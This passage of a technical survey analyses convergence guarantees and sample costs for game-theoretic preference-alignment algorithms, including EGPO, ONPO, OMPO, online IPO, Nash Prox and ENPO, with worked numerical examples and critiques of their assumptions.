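The rates below assume exact updates. T counts updates or rounds, whose cost differs between methods, and Hedge is included as a baseline.

| Method and source of the guarantee | Target | Which policy | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge in self-play | Von Neumann winner | Average | Gap shrinks as 1/√T |
| Nash-MD, falling step size (Munos and colleagues) | Regularised solution | Last | KL at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) |
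| INPO, July 2024 theorem (Zhang and colleagues) | Regularised solution | Average | Gap shrinks as 1/√T |
| Mirror descent, including exact INPO (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues) | Regularised solution | Last | KL bound multiplied by 1 − ηβ/2 per update |
| MPO, fixed magnet (*Magnetic Preference Optimization*) | Regularised solution | Last | KL bound multiplied by 1/(1 + ηβ) per update |
| Best-reply mirror descent (Koriyama and Liang) | Regularised solution | Last | KL bound multiplied by 1/(1 + η) per round, with η up to 1/d² |
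| MPO, moving magnet (*Magnetic Preference Optimization*) | Von Neumann winner | Last | Converges, no explicit rate |
| COMAL (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues) | Von Neumann winner | Last | Converges, no explicit rate |

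## How do look-ahead updates speed up convergence?

A weak KL penalty keeps the regularised solution close to the von Neumann winner, but ordinary mirror descent is then guaranteed to converge only with very small steps. Look-ahead methods allow larger steps because each player responds to the opponent's predicted next policy as well as its current one.

### A trial step

In the extragradient method, both players take an ordinary gradient step as a trial and measure the gradient at the point they reach. They then return to where they started and apply the new gradient from there. In the game f(x, y) = xy, the trial point is

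x' = x_t + ηy_t and y' = y_t − ηx_t,

and the actual step is

x_{t+1} = x_t + ηy' = (1 − η²)x_t + ηy_t

y_{t+1} = y_t − ηx' = (1 − η²)y_t − ηx_t.

If we square both and add them, the cross terms cancel, so each step multiplies x² + y² by

(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴.

This is less than 1 for every η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1 it is 0.9901, so players who start at distance 1 from the solution are at distance 0.61 after 100 steps. With plain descent-ascent, they would be at distance 1.64.

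A plain step ends slightly outside the players' current circle. The trial point is a little further round, so the gradient there points slightly inwards. This inward pull is about twice as large as the overshoot.

Ideally, the players would use the gradient at the point they will move to, which would multiply x² + y² by 1/(1 + η²). They can't know that point in advance, but the trial step approximates it well. For η = 0.1, the ideal factor is 0.990099 and the extragradient factor is 0.9901.

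The trial step also makes weak penalties usable. With a penalty weight of 0.01 and steps of 0.1, plain gradient players spiral outwards, while extragradient players are at distance 0.55 after 100 steps. But each extragradient step needs two gradient measurements.

### EGPO

Zhou and colleagues apply this idea to the regularised preference game. Each round of their algorithm, EGPO, has two lines:

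log π_{t+½}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ π_t) + constant

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ π_{t+½}) + constant

The first line is the ordinary mirror descent update, which produces the trial policy. The second line starts again from π_t but uses win rates against the trial policy. Unlike Nash-MD, EGPO has no residual error with a fixed step size, because the trial policy equals the current policy at the solution.

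If the win rates are exact and η is at most 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1), where |Y| is the number of possible responses, the last policy satisfies

KL(π_β ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T KL(π_β ‖ π_0).

The proof tracks how one update changes the divergence. The penalty shrinks the divergence by a fraction ηβ. The only term that could increase it arises because the new policy responds to the trial policy instead of to itself. That term is at most proportional to η times the squared sizes of the two moves (from π_t to the trial policy, and from there to π_{t+1}). The calculation also produces negative terms in those squared sizes, which outweigh it when η is small.

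The step size no longer has to shrink with β, so the number of updates grows as 1/β instead of 1/β². In our three-response cycle, cutting the bound by a factor of 100 takes about 325 updates with β = 0.1 and 3,200 with β = 0.01, compared with 470 and 46,000 for ordinary mirror descent. But EGPO measures win rates twice per update, so its guarantee requires more measurements than mirror descent's at β = 0.1. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with exact updates and equal step sizes, EGPO's advantage was also largest at β = 0.01, and mirror descent performed about as well with larger penalties.

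### From the regularised game to the original one

A small enough β makes the regularised solution almost as good as a von Neumann winner. If the reference policy is uniform, no rival's KL divergence from it can exceed ln |Y|, so no rival beats the regularised solution by more than β ln |Y|. The duality gap is the sum of this margin over both players, so it is at most 2β ln |Y|.

To get a gap of ε, Zhou and colleagues set

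β = ε/(4 ln |Y|).

The penalty then accounts for at most half of ε, which leaves the other half for the error from stopping after finitely many updates. This error is multiplied by 1 − ηβ at each update, so the algorithm needs about 1/(ηβ) updates, up to logarithmic factors, which is proportional to 1/ε if η is fixed. The guarantee holds for the last policy and does not require changing the reference policy.

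### What if a response can be any text?

The limit on η depends on |Y| itself, which is enormous for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. The theorem allows a step size of roughly 10^−470, so a run of any feasible length would leave the policy essentially unchanged.

The limit is stricter than necessary, though. Zhou and colleagues derive it from an inequality that bounds the preference matrix by its largest row sum, which can be as large as |Y|. The inequality also holds with the matrix's largest single entry, which is at most 1 because the entries are win rates. With this change, the exact theorem holds for every η up to 1/(β + 1), regardless of the number of responses.

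The number of responses still affects β, but only through its logarithm. For the 100-token responses, ln |Y| is about 1,082, so a gap of 0.1 requires β = 0.000023 and about 590,000 updates. Each update would need the exact win rate of every possible text. The theorem also assumes that training starts from the uniform policy, which for a language model means random strings of tokens. A developer would start from a trained model instead, which weakens the guarantee against rivals far from that model, as with Hedge.

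### Reusing the last gradient

Optimistic methods avoid the second measurement by using the last gradient as a prediction of the next one. In the game f(x, y) = xy, the update is

x_{t+1} = x_t + η(2y_t − y_{t−1}) and y_{t+1} = y_t − η(2x_t − x_{t−1}).

The update counts the latest gradient twice, once as the result of the current round and once as the prediction for the next, and subtracts the previous prediction. If the first step is an ordinary gradient step, players who start at distance 1 with η = 0.1 are again at distance 0.61 after 100 steps, but they have measured 100 gradients instead of 200.

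Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, bring optimism to the preference game without a penalty. Their algorithm, Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), keeps two policies:

log π'_{t+1}(y) = log π'_t(y) + η P(y ≻ π_t) + constant

log π_{t+1}(y) = log π'_{t+1}(y) + η P(y ≻ π_t) + constant

The auxiliary policy π' accumulates the win rates observed so far. The policy that generates responses, π, adds the latest win rates a second time as a prediction of the next round's. Both updates use the same win rates, so one batch of comparisons per round is enough. For language models, ONPO fits each update with a squared loss like INPO's, but without the reference term.

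The average policy's duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for earlier self-play methods. The proof starts from a bound that holds for any sequence of win rates. If D is the largest KL divergence of any rival from the starting policy, regret is at most

D/η + η × (sum of squared prediction errors) − (1/(4η)) × (sum of squared policy changes).

A prediction error is the largest change in any response's win rate since the previous round, and a policy change is the sum of the absolute changes in the responses' probabilities. In self-play with a fixed judge, win rates change only when the policy changes, and by no more than the policy change. If η is at most 1/2, the last term therefore cancels the prediction errors, except in the first round, which has no previous round to predict from. The regret is then at most D/η + η, however long training lasts.

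With η = 1/2, the gap is at most (4D + 1)/T. The theorem's bound is 4√D/T, but the proof supports this only when D is at most 1/4, because the step size can't exceed 1/2. For three responses and a uniform start, D is ln 3, so the gap after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.00054, compared with Hedge's bound of 0.0148.

The same calculation applies when the judge changes occasionally. Each sudden change causes one bad prediction, which adds at most η to the regret. If the judge changes every round, the bound with a fixed η grows in proportion to T, and the learner has to use smaller steps to bring the growth back down to √T.

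The next table shows how many rounds guarantee a gap of 0.01 in our three-response cycle. An evaluation means finding every response's exact win rate against one policy. The methods with a penalty use a uniform reference and β = 0.0023.

| Method | Which policy | Updates | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Average | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| Mirror descent on the regularised game | Last | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
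| EGPO, published step limit | Last | 29,000 | 58,000 |
| EGPO, η = 1/(β + 1) | Last | 4,100 | 8,200 |
| ONPO, η = 1/2 | Average | 540 | 540 |

These guarantees have little bearing on the language-model experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained for three to five rounds. The largest possible gap is 1, and after five rounds the bound is below that only if D is less than 1. They also set η = 100, which is 200 times the theorem's limit. With η that large, an exact update would multiply the odds of choosing one response over another by about 22,000 if its win rate were 0.1 higher. Each fit lasted only one or two passes over the data, so the models probably changed much less than that. ONPO may still work well in practice, but the 1/T theorem doesn't explain why.

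### Does ONPO's last policy converge?

In their comparison table, Zhou and colleagues list a guarantee for ONPO's average policy but none for its last policy. The table cites the preprint, and its entry is correct for the 1/T theorem. It is incomplete as a description of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, where Zhang and colleagues claim in a separate theorem that the last policy converges at a linear rate. This means that the bound on the policy's divergence from the von Neumann winner shrinks by a constant factor each round.

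The last-policy theorem guarantees linear convergence but doesn't give the constant factor, so a developer can't use it to calculate how many rounds are enough. It requires η to be at most 1/8 and relies on an analysis of general constant-sum games by Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues (2020). In our cycle, when the policy starts close to the winner and η = 1/8, the divergence takes about 26,000 rounds to fall by a factor of 100. If every preference margin were half as large, it would take four times as long.

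The theorem also assumes that there is only one von Neumann winner. This fails if the winner gives any probability to either of two paraphrases that judges treat as equivalent, because moving probability from one to the other produces another winner. I therefore doubt that the assumption often holds for language models.

Zhou and colleagues describe EGPO as the only method in their comparison with a finite-time guarantee for the last policy in the original game. The published ONPO theorem weakens that claim, but EGPO's guarantee is still more usable because its bound lets us calculate how many updates are needed and doesn't require a unique winner.

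### More than two players

With exact updates, ONPO is the self-play version of an older algorithm, Optimistic Hedge:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η(2g_t(y) − g_{t−1}(y))),

where g_t(y) is the gain of response y in round t. Cai and colleagues used this variant of Hedge in their reduction from the average policy to the last.

Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, extends the constant regret bound to games with any number of players whose payoffs need not add up to a constant. This could describe several models that compete for the approval of different judges. When every player uses the algorithm and sees the expected payoff of each option, a player with K options has regret of at most

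(ln K)/η + Cη

after any number of rounds, provided that η is small enough. The best earlier bound for this algorithm grew with the logarithm of T.

For the two-player preference game, ONPO's proof already gives regret that doesn't grow with T. Ha's result is new for broader games, where low regret leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium. This weaker solution is a joint distribution over all players' choices in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed option.

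The result is also hard to use for choosing a step size, because the proof shows that C and the largest permitted η exist without giving their values. Both depend only on the numbers of players and options. Ha discloses using generative AI to develop and write proof arguments, and takes responsibility for the result. The paper dates from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

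### Conversations with several turns

*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) applies optimism to conversations. Two players begin with the same prompt and hold separate conversations of H turns. At each turn, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the model's next answer, and the user's reply may depend on both. A judge compares the two conversations after every turn, and a player's payoff is its probability of being preferred, summed over the H turns.

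This scoring favours an early lead. In a four-turn conversation, a player whose conversation is preferred 80% of the time from the first turn earns 3.2 points out of 4. A player who is preferred 50% of the time until the last turn, and then 80%, earns 2.3. Wu and colleagues want early turns to earn this extra credit, but it may be the wrong incentive when the user mainly cares about the final answer.

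The chance of a particular conversation is a product of probabilities from every turn, so the payoff isn't linear in the policy's turn-by-turn probabilities. Their algorithm, OMPO, therefore works with occupancy measures. An occupancy measure d_h(s, a) is the probability that the conversation reaches state s at turn h and the model then gives answer a. The payoff is linear in these quantities, so the optimistic update applies almost unchanged:

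d_{t+1} maximises η⟨d, 2r_t − r_{t−1}⟩ − 𝔻(d, d_t).

Here r_t contains the win rates against conversations from the current policy, the angle brackets denote the average under d, and 𝔻 is a divergence such as KL. The maximisation is only over occupancy measures that some policy could produce. Dividing d_h(s, a) by the total probability of state s then recovers the policy.

With exact updates and a small enough η, OMPO reaches an ε-approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, within

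10H ln(1/d_min)/(ηε)

updates, where d_min is the smallest occupancy probability under the reference policy. The version without optimism needs a number proportional to H⁴/ε². The dependence on H in OMPO's bound is stronger than it looks, because d_min is a product over turns and its logarithm grows with the length of the conversation. The guarantee covers the policy recovered from the average occupancy measure, so it doesn't apply to the last policy.

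In ten randomly generated grid worlds, small enough for exact calculation, OMPO came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while the version without optimism took 2,000. The language-model version drops much of this structure. Wu and colleagues score each answer against other answers at the same turn, ignoring its effect on later turns, and train for only three rounds. In a test of the version without optimism, including later turns helped slightly in the first two rounds but made little difference by the third. The grid worlds are therefore better evidence for the faster rate than the language-model experiments.

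## What still holds for neural networks and noisy gradients?

The convergence rates for mirror descent, EGPO and ONPO assume exact win rates and a policy stored as a table, in which each response has its own parameter. Training a neural network on sampled comparisons meets neither condition. The proofs for INPO and SPPO also assume that training fully minimises a loss in every round. In practice, developers take only a limited number of gradient steps before starting the next round, so errors can accumulate.

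### Online IPO is self-play

One result needs no table. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that following the gradient of an online version of IPO is the same, on average, as self-play in the regularised game. To see why, define

h(y, y') = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y')/π_ref(y')),

which measures how much more the policy favours y over y' than the reference policy does. IPO minimises the average of [h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β)]² over pairs of winners and losers.

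If the pairs come from a fixed policy, the solution is the best reply to that policy. In our three-response cycle, with β = 0.1, uniform data and a uniform reference, the solution gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.688, 0.130 and 0.181, and C beats a response drawn from it 54% of the time. Online IPO instead draws both responses from the current policy. It treats these responses as fixed when computing the gradient, because training could otherwise lower the loss by producing pairs that are easy to fit.

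Take one such pair, and let I be 1 if y wins and 0 if y' wins. Either way, the gradient of the loss is

(2/β) × [∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y')] × [1/2 − I + βh(y, y')].

In self-play, the policy climbs the gradient of its own payoff, P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), while the opponent π' is a frozen copy of it. This gradient is the average, over responses y drawn from π, of

∇log π(y) × [P(y ≻ π) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

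To connect the two, average the IPO gradient over all pairs and outcomes. Swapping y and y' reverses the sign of both brackets, so we can keep only the ∇log π(y) part and double it. Averaging over y' turns P(y ≻ y') into P(y ≻ π). The remaining constants drop out because ∇log π(y) averages to zero. The result is −4/β times the self-play gradient, and since training descends the loss but climbs the payoff, both updates point the same way. (Calandriello and colleagues give the factor as 2/β, but the constant only rescales the learning rate.)

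Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the gradient for a single pair also matches the one computed by REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, up to a constant and a limit on extreme values. REINFORCE raises the log-probability of a sampled response in proportion to its payoff minus a baseline, which reduces noise. Here each response's baseline comes from the other response in the pair, so one comparison updates both.

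Suppose β = 0.1 and h(y, y') = 2. If y wins, the last bracket is −0.3, which pushes the policy further towards y. If y loses, the bracket is 0.7, which pushes the policy away from y more than twice as hard. The two pushes cancel on average when y wins 70% of the time.

Online IPO and online DPO can converge to different policies. If response A beats response B 90% of the time, β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform, online IPO converges to choosing A about 60% of the time, which is the regularised solution, while online DPO converges to 90%. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, the regularised solution is never a resting point of online DPO unless the responses are evenly matched.

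They also propose IPO-MD, which draws the pairs from Nash-MD's geometric mixture of the current and reference policies. Its updates differ from those of Nash-MD's policy-gradient version, but both have the same fixed point. Mixing that fixed point with the reference, with weight α on the reference, gives the exact solution of the regularised game with penalty β/(1 − α). With β = 0.1 and α = 0.125, the penalty is 0.114. However, Zhang and colleagues note that language models have too many possible responses to compute the mixture exactly. IPO-MD therefore mixes the two models' predictions one token at a time, which produces a different distribution over whole responses.

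### EGPO without an inner problem

Zhou and colleagues use a more general online IPO loss to carry out EGPO's update without solving an inner problem. It compares two responses, y and y', through their win rates against an opponent μ, and minimises the average of

[h(y, y') − (P(y ≻ μ) − P(y' ≻ μ))/β]².

When the policy is a table, each half of an EGPO round is exactly one gradient step on this loss, with the current policy as μ in the first half and the trial policy as μ in the second. The developer can replace the win rates with single comparisons by drawing a third response y'' from μ, asking the judge to compare it with y and with y', and using the difference between the two results. The gradient is still correct on average.

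The equivalence requires y and y' to be drawn uniformly from all responses. EGPO's update moves every response's log-probability the same fraction, ηβ, of the way towards its target, and uniform sampling matches this by giving every response equal weight in the gradient. If the pairs were drawn from the policy itself, each response's parameter would change in proportion to the response's probability. With three responses, the parameter of one with a probability of 0.1% would change about 300 times more slowly than under uniform sampling. The solution would stay the same as long as every response had nonzero probability, but the updates would no longer be EGPO's, so its convergence rate would not apply.

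A uniform draw from all possible texts is almost always gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues aim to draw uniformly from meaningful responses. They approximate this by sampling from the current policy with top-k 10 and temperature 2. Top-k 10 restricts each choice to the ten most likely next tokens. Temperature 2 takes the square root of their probabilities and rescales them, so a token that was four times as likely as another becomes twice as likely.

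The result is more varied than ordinary sampling but far from uniform. Suppose a model always chooses between two tokens with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. At temperature 2, a response that repeats the likelier token 100 times is still about 10^15 times as probable as one that repeats the other token 100 times.

The equivalence also sets the learning rate at ηβ|Y|/4, where |Y| is the number of responses. A uniformly sampled pair contains only a tiny share of a large response set, so the step has to be large to compensate. Such a learning rate is unusable for a language model, where a step on one pair also changes every other response.

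### EGPO's noise floor

Zhou and colleagues also analyse EGPO with estimated win rates. They assume that the errors average to zero, are independent across responses, and are no more prone to extreme values than a normal distribution with variance σ². With the same step-size limit as before, the expected divergence KL(π_β ‖ π_T) is at most

(1 − ηβ)^T KL(π_β ‖ π_0) + 4σ² log(3|Y|)/β.

Noise doesn't change the rate in the first term, but the second term is a floor that more updates don't lower. If we estimate each win rate from m independent comparisons, σ² is at most 1/(4m), and the floor for our cycle with β = 0.1 is 22/m. Lowering the floor to 0.01 takes about 2,200 comparisons for each measurement of a win rate, or 13,200 per update, because EGPO measures the win rates of all three responses twice. Reaching the same floor with β = 0.01 takes ten times as many.

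The floor is probably too pessimistic when steps are small. Near the solution, each update adds noise in proportion to η and removes a fraction ηβ of the accumulated deviation, so the remaining variance should be proportional to ησ²/β. Smaller steps should therefore average out more noise, although the theorem doesn't show this.

For language models, the bound may instead be too optimistic. σ² can depend on the number of responses, so that number can matter more than the logarithm suggests. When one sampled pair stands in for all the responses, the learning rate scales up its gradient, including the noise, by a factor proportional to |Y|. A trained judge can also make the same mistake every time, and such errors don't average to zero.

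### When do self-play gradients converge?

Tiapkin and colleagues drop the assumption that every response has its own parameter. They study ordinary self-play gradients, and therefore online IPO, for policies with general parameters θ. They measure a policy's suboptimality by how far a rival's payoff against it in the regularised game can exceed one half, which is half the regularised duality gap. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

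- Moving the parameters by a distance of 1 changes the policy's probabilities by at most G in total.
- The gradient changes smoothly, at a rate of at most L.
- The squared length of the gradient is at least 2m times the suboptimality, apart from an error ε_PL. This is an approximate Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, and it rules out places where the gradient vanishes although a rival could still gain a lot.
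- After each step, the algorithm may adjust the parameters, for instance to keep probabilities away from zero, but the adjustment must not increase the suboptimality.
- The gradient estimates have limited bias, and their noise variance falls in proportion to the number of pairs in the batch.

They also require βm ≥ G². The reason is that the opponent is a copy of the policy, so every update changes the best reply that the policy has to withstand. Write the suboptimality as S² and the gradient as g. A small exact step of size γ improves the policy's payoff against the old opponent by about γ‖g‖². The opponent's movement can cancel at most

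γG‖g‖S/√(2β)

of this. The third assumption makes ‖g‖ at least √(2m) × S when ε_PL is zero, so the improvement is larger whenever βm > G²/4. The stricter condition in the theorem leaves room for steps that are not infinitesimally small. With exact gradients and a step size of 1/(2L), the suboptimality then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − m/(4L) per update, down to a remainder proportional to ε_PL/m.

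The condition requires strong regularisation even in the simplest case. With two responses and one parameter for each, G² is 1/2 and m is at most β/2, so β must be at least 1. If one response always beats the other, the regularised solution at β = 1 with a uniform reference gives it a probability of only 62%.

Tiapkin and colleagues don't know whether the method needs this condition or only their proof does. For a policy stored as a table, the condition isn't needed close to the solution, because the penalty's inward pull there makes small enough steps with exact gradients converge for any positive β. The difficult cases are policies that start far from the solution, networks with shared weights, and noisy gradients.

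### Why the batches have to grow

In ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a fixed objective, with step size γ, noise raises the error by an amount proportional to γ² per step. Progress is proportional to γ, so the noise becomes negligible by comparison as the steps shrink. The moving best reply adds a noise term proportional to γ, so smaller steps reduce this noise and the progress by the same factor. The gradients must therefore become more accurate, and in the theorem the batch size grows in proportion to t while the step size falls as 1/t.

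For a softmax table (one parameter per response) without contexts, Tiapkin and colleagues prove that reaching a suboptimality of ε takes about 1/ε updates, up to logarithmic factors. Because the batches grow, this requires about 1/ε² comparisons. With contexts, such as prompts, the counts rise to 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons, and the final error also includes ε_PL. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about 100 times as many comparisons without contexts and 10,000 times as many with them.

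The difference comes from very rare responses, whose log-probability ratios can produce huge gradients. The algorithm cuts off extreme values, which reduces noise but introduces bias. The cut-off only has to grow with log(1/ε) without contexts, but the proof needs one of order 1/√ε with contexts, because some prompts may have much rarer responses than others. The lower counts also hold with contexts if 1/π_min has a finite average over prompts, where π_min is the smallest probability the reference policy gives to any response to a prompt. That average also affects the constants hidden in the counts, and for a language model 1/π_min is at least the number of possible responses.

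### Proximal point

The proximal point method avoids the lower limit on β by solving a series of easier games. In round k, each player's objective includes the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy and a second KL penalty, with weight β/η, for moving away from the previous round's policy π_k. The solution of this game becomes π_{k+1}. Unlike COMAL, which replaces the reference policy, this method keeps the original one throughout, so it converges to the solution of the original regularised game.

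The two penalties act like a single one with weight β(1 + 1/η), centred on a geometric mixture of the reference policy and π_k. If β and η are both 0.1, this weight is 1.1, which is above the minimum of 1 in the two-response example. If every round's game is solved to within an error ε_PP, the divergence satisfies

KL(π_β ‖ π_k) ≤ (1 + η/2)^(−k) KL(π_β ‖ π_0) + 2ε_PP/β².

With η = 0.1, reducing the first term by a factor of 100 takes 95 rounds. With η = 1 it takes 12, but if β = 0.1, each round's game then has a total penalty weight of 0.2 and is harder to solve. The inner games also need accurate solutions, because ε_PP is multiplied by 200 when β = 0.1.

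Tiapkin and colleagues solve each inner game with self-play gradients. They prove that, for any β up to 1, the last policy reaches the target accuracy with the same order of updates and comparisons as before. This result does not require βm ≥ G² in the original game, but it still depends on the other regularity assumptions, along with one that links gradients in the parameters to gradients in the probabilities.

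### Nash Prox

The practical version, Nash Prox, never stops to solve an inner game. It keeps a second copy of the network, called the target, in place of the previous round's policy. After every gradient step, it updates the target's weights by

θ_target ← (1 − κ)θ_target + κθ.

The loss adds only the target network and its penalty to online IPO. A small κ makes the target follow slowly, and about 1/κ gradient steps correspond to one proximal round. But a moving average of weights is not the solution of any particular game, and the convergence theorem doesn't cover it.

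Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox on a synthetic game with random matrices as contexts. A low-rank formula turned each matrix into preferences that no Bradley-Terry model can reproduce, and a neural network learned the policy. They set the target's penalty to ten times β and κ to 1/(0.3t + 1) at step t, so κ fell from 1 to about 0.03 after 100 steps.

Averaged over 25 random seeds, Nash Prox had lower suboptimality than online IPO, online DPO, Nash-MD and EGPO. Suboptimality rose at times for all the baselines, and online DPO diverged. EGPO's two steps guarantee convergence for tabular policies, but they did not stabilise training in this experiment.

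This is good evidence that tabular guarantees can fail to carry over to networks. Tiapkin and colleagues call the uneven progress a direct demonstration that the condition on β is necessary, which seems too strong because shared weights or noisy gradients could also cause uneven progress. Nash Prox also has two extra settings to tune, and it is unclear how well the chosen values would suit other games.

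The target network does need less compute in practice. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of their language-model experiments because they estimated that the existing implementations would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. Nash-MD was slow because it samples from mixtures, and EGPO because its code repeatedly moves the optimiser in and out of memory.

### What remains unproved for a transformer

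Tiapkin and colleagues verify their assumptions for softmax tables and for Fisher-nondegenerate policies, in which every small change to the parameters must noticeably change the policy. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, generally violate this requirement. For example, doubling the weights that produce the queries in a standard attention layer and halving those that produce the keys leaves the output unchanged. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition could still hold for a transformer, but it would need a different proof.

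One reason for doubt is that when a policy almost never gives a response, the gradient that would make that response more likely is tiny. With two possible responses, a policy that gives one of them 99.9% of the time has a gradient about 250 times smaller than an evenly split policy at the same log-odds distance from the solution. If the policy is a table, the algorithm can adjust the parameters to keep every probability above a minimum, but a language model has far too many possible responses for that.

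The smoothness assumptions are also doubtful. A transformer multiplies many weight matrices together, so its output can become arbitrarily sensitive to one weight if others are large. Fixed values of G and L could hold only while the weights stay within some range, and the training algorithm would have to keep them there.

The theorem also assumes growing batches and plain gradient steps. Calandriello and colleagues instead trained online IPO with a constant batch size of 32 and Adafactor, an optimiser that rescales the gradient for each parameter.

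It is also hard to check whether a trained model is close to the solution. In a game with a short list of responses, a formula gives the best reply to any policy, and therefore the policy's suboptimality. For a language model, finding a strong reply takes a separate training run, and the result is only a lower bound on what the best reply could gain.

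## How many comparisons does it take to learn the game?

Most of the convergence results so far are stated in numbers of updates, but a developer pays for comparisons. Suppose the preference function is unknown but fixed, rather than changed by an adversary. Each comparison covers only two responses, so the number needed to learn the function depends on which pairs the learner compares.

### How sampling from the current policy gets stuck

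INPO and online IPO draw both responses in each comparison from the current policy. The comparisons are therefore mostly between responses the policy already tends to give, and a response that would beat them may never appear.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that this can happen to INPO in a game with three responses. Response *a* always beats *b*, *b* always beats *c*, and *a* and *c* are evenly matched. The reference policy gives *a* and *c* with probability ε each and *b* the rest of the time, where ε = exp(−1/(4β)). With β = 0.05, the reference policy gives *b* 98.7% of the time, while the solution of the regularised game gives *a* 77% of the time, *b* 9% and *c* 14%.

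INPO starts from the reference policy, so nearly all its early pairs are two copies of b. For such a pair, the log-ratios in INPO's loss cancel, so the loss is the same for every policy and its gradient is zero. The policy can't change until a pair contains a or c, and only a fraction of about 4ε do. The expected wait is 37 pairs with β = 0.05, 67,000 with β = 0.02 and 18 billion with β = 0.01.

The wait grows so fast because a weaker penalty makes rarer responses worth giving. In this example, a policy that always gives a has a penalty of β log(1/ε), which is 1/4 for every β. Since a beats b every time, the policy's payoff against the reference policy is about 3/4 after the penalty, compared with 1/2 for the reference policy itself.

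This is a worst case. In Nan and colleagues' language-model runs, INPO with β = 0.0025 improved on its starting model within three rounds of 20,000 prompts, even though exp(1/(4β)) is about 10^43 at that β. A good starting model probably gives strong responses often enough that they appear in its samples. The proof shows that INPO has no useful guarantee for small β without some assumption like this.

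A fixed dataset can't be relied on to cover the comparisons needed to learn the game. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, give an offline guarantee that requires the data to cover the equilibrium policy's responses paired with those of every possible opponent. To see whether this is realistic, they measured the KL divergence between two language models, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, on 15,000 prompts. It averaged 456, so a typical response from one model was about e^456 times less likely under the other.

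### A second policy that looks for uncertainty

Ye and colleagues therefore let the learner choose comparisons for the information they provide. Their online algorithm starts with a finite list of candidate preference functions, which must include the true one. Each round has four steps:

1. Find P̂, the candidate that makes the recorded results most likely.
2. Solve the regularised game for P̂. The solution is the main policy, π.
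3. Choose another policy, the enhancer π', to maximise the uncertainty about how π would do against it.
4. Draw one response from each policy for each of m prompts, and ask the judge which is better.

The uncertainty in step 3 is the largest value, over all candidates P, of

|P(π ≻ π') − P̂(π ≻ π')| / √(λ + D),

where D adds up the squared differences between P and P̂ on past comparisons (averaged within each round) and λ is a small constant. The ratio is large when a candidate agrees with P̂ about the past but disagrees about this match. In the three-response game, comparisons of b with itself can't distinguish "a always beats b" from "a and b tie", so the enhancer has a reason to try a.

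Each informative comparison makes later surprises less likely. The eluder coefficient d measures the total surprise possible, defined as the largest sum of squared uncertainties over any sequence of rounds, with each round's contribution capped at 1. For a model linear in its features, d is roughly the number of features, up to logarithmic factors.

If there are N candidates, the theorem calls for T rounds, where T is at least 2d, and

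m = 18T log(2TN/δ)/ε²

comparisons per round. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of the T main policies then holds every rival's payoff in the regularised game to at most 1/2 + ε. With 1,000 candidates, T = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this takes about 2.3 million comparisons. Halving ε quadruples the number, but the formula contains no exponential in 1/β.

The algorithm is hard to run because it has to solve a game exactly and search all policies for the most uncertain one. For language models, Ye and colleagues approximate the equilibrium with online IPO and replace the enhancer with a tournament that picks the best of four responses from the main policy. This favours good responses over uncertain ones. It can also only find responses that the main policy already gives, so it would barely shorten the wait for response a in the three-response game.

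### Exploring without a preference model

Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), the algorithm that Nan and colleagues propose, works with policies directly. It adds an explorer policy to a training loop like INPO's:

1. Draw pairs with one response from an earlier version of the policy and one from the explorer, and add them to a store.
2. Estimate every stored response's win rate against the current policy by comparing it with fresh samples from that policy.
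3. Fit the next policy to the mirror descent update on the stored pairs. An extra term rewards it for giving high probability to the current policy's own samples, which keeps it from moving too far.
4. Choose a new explorer.

The search in step 4 resembles the search for an enhancer, but the disagreement is now between policies. Let π_t be the new policy. The search looks for an alternative policy π and an explorer ω that maximise

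[E_prev log(π_t/π) − E_ω log(π_t/π)]² / (λ + D').

Here E_prev and E_ω average over responses from the previous policy and the explorer, and D' measures how much π_t and π disagree on the stored pairs. In the three-response game, pairs of b and b add nothing to D'. Policies that assign different probabilities to a and c therefore look equally plausible, and the search picks an explorer that usually responds with a or c. The learner encounters both responses within a few rounds, even when β is 0.01.

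ENPO's regret over T rounds grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and roughly as 1/β² when β is small, with no exponential factor. The theorem assumes a finite list of policies that includes the equilibrium and the mirror descent updates. Its bound also contains a coefficient, similar to the eluder coefficient, that has to be small.

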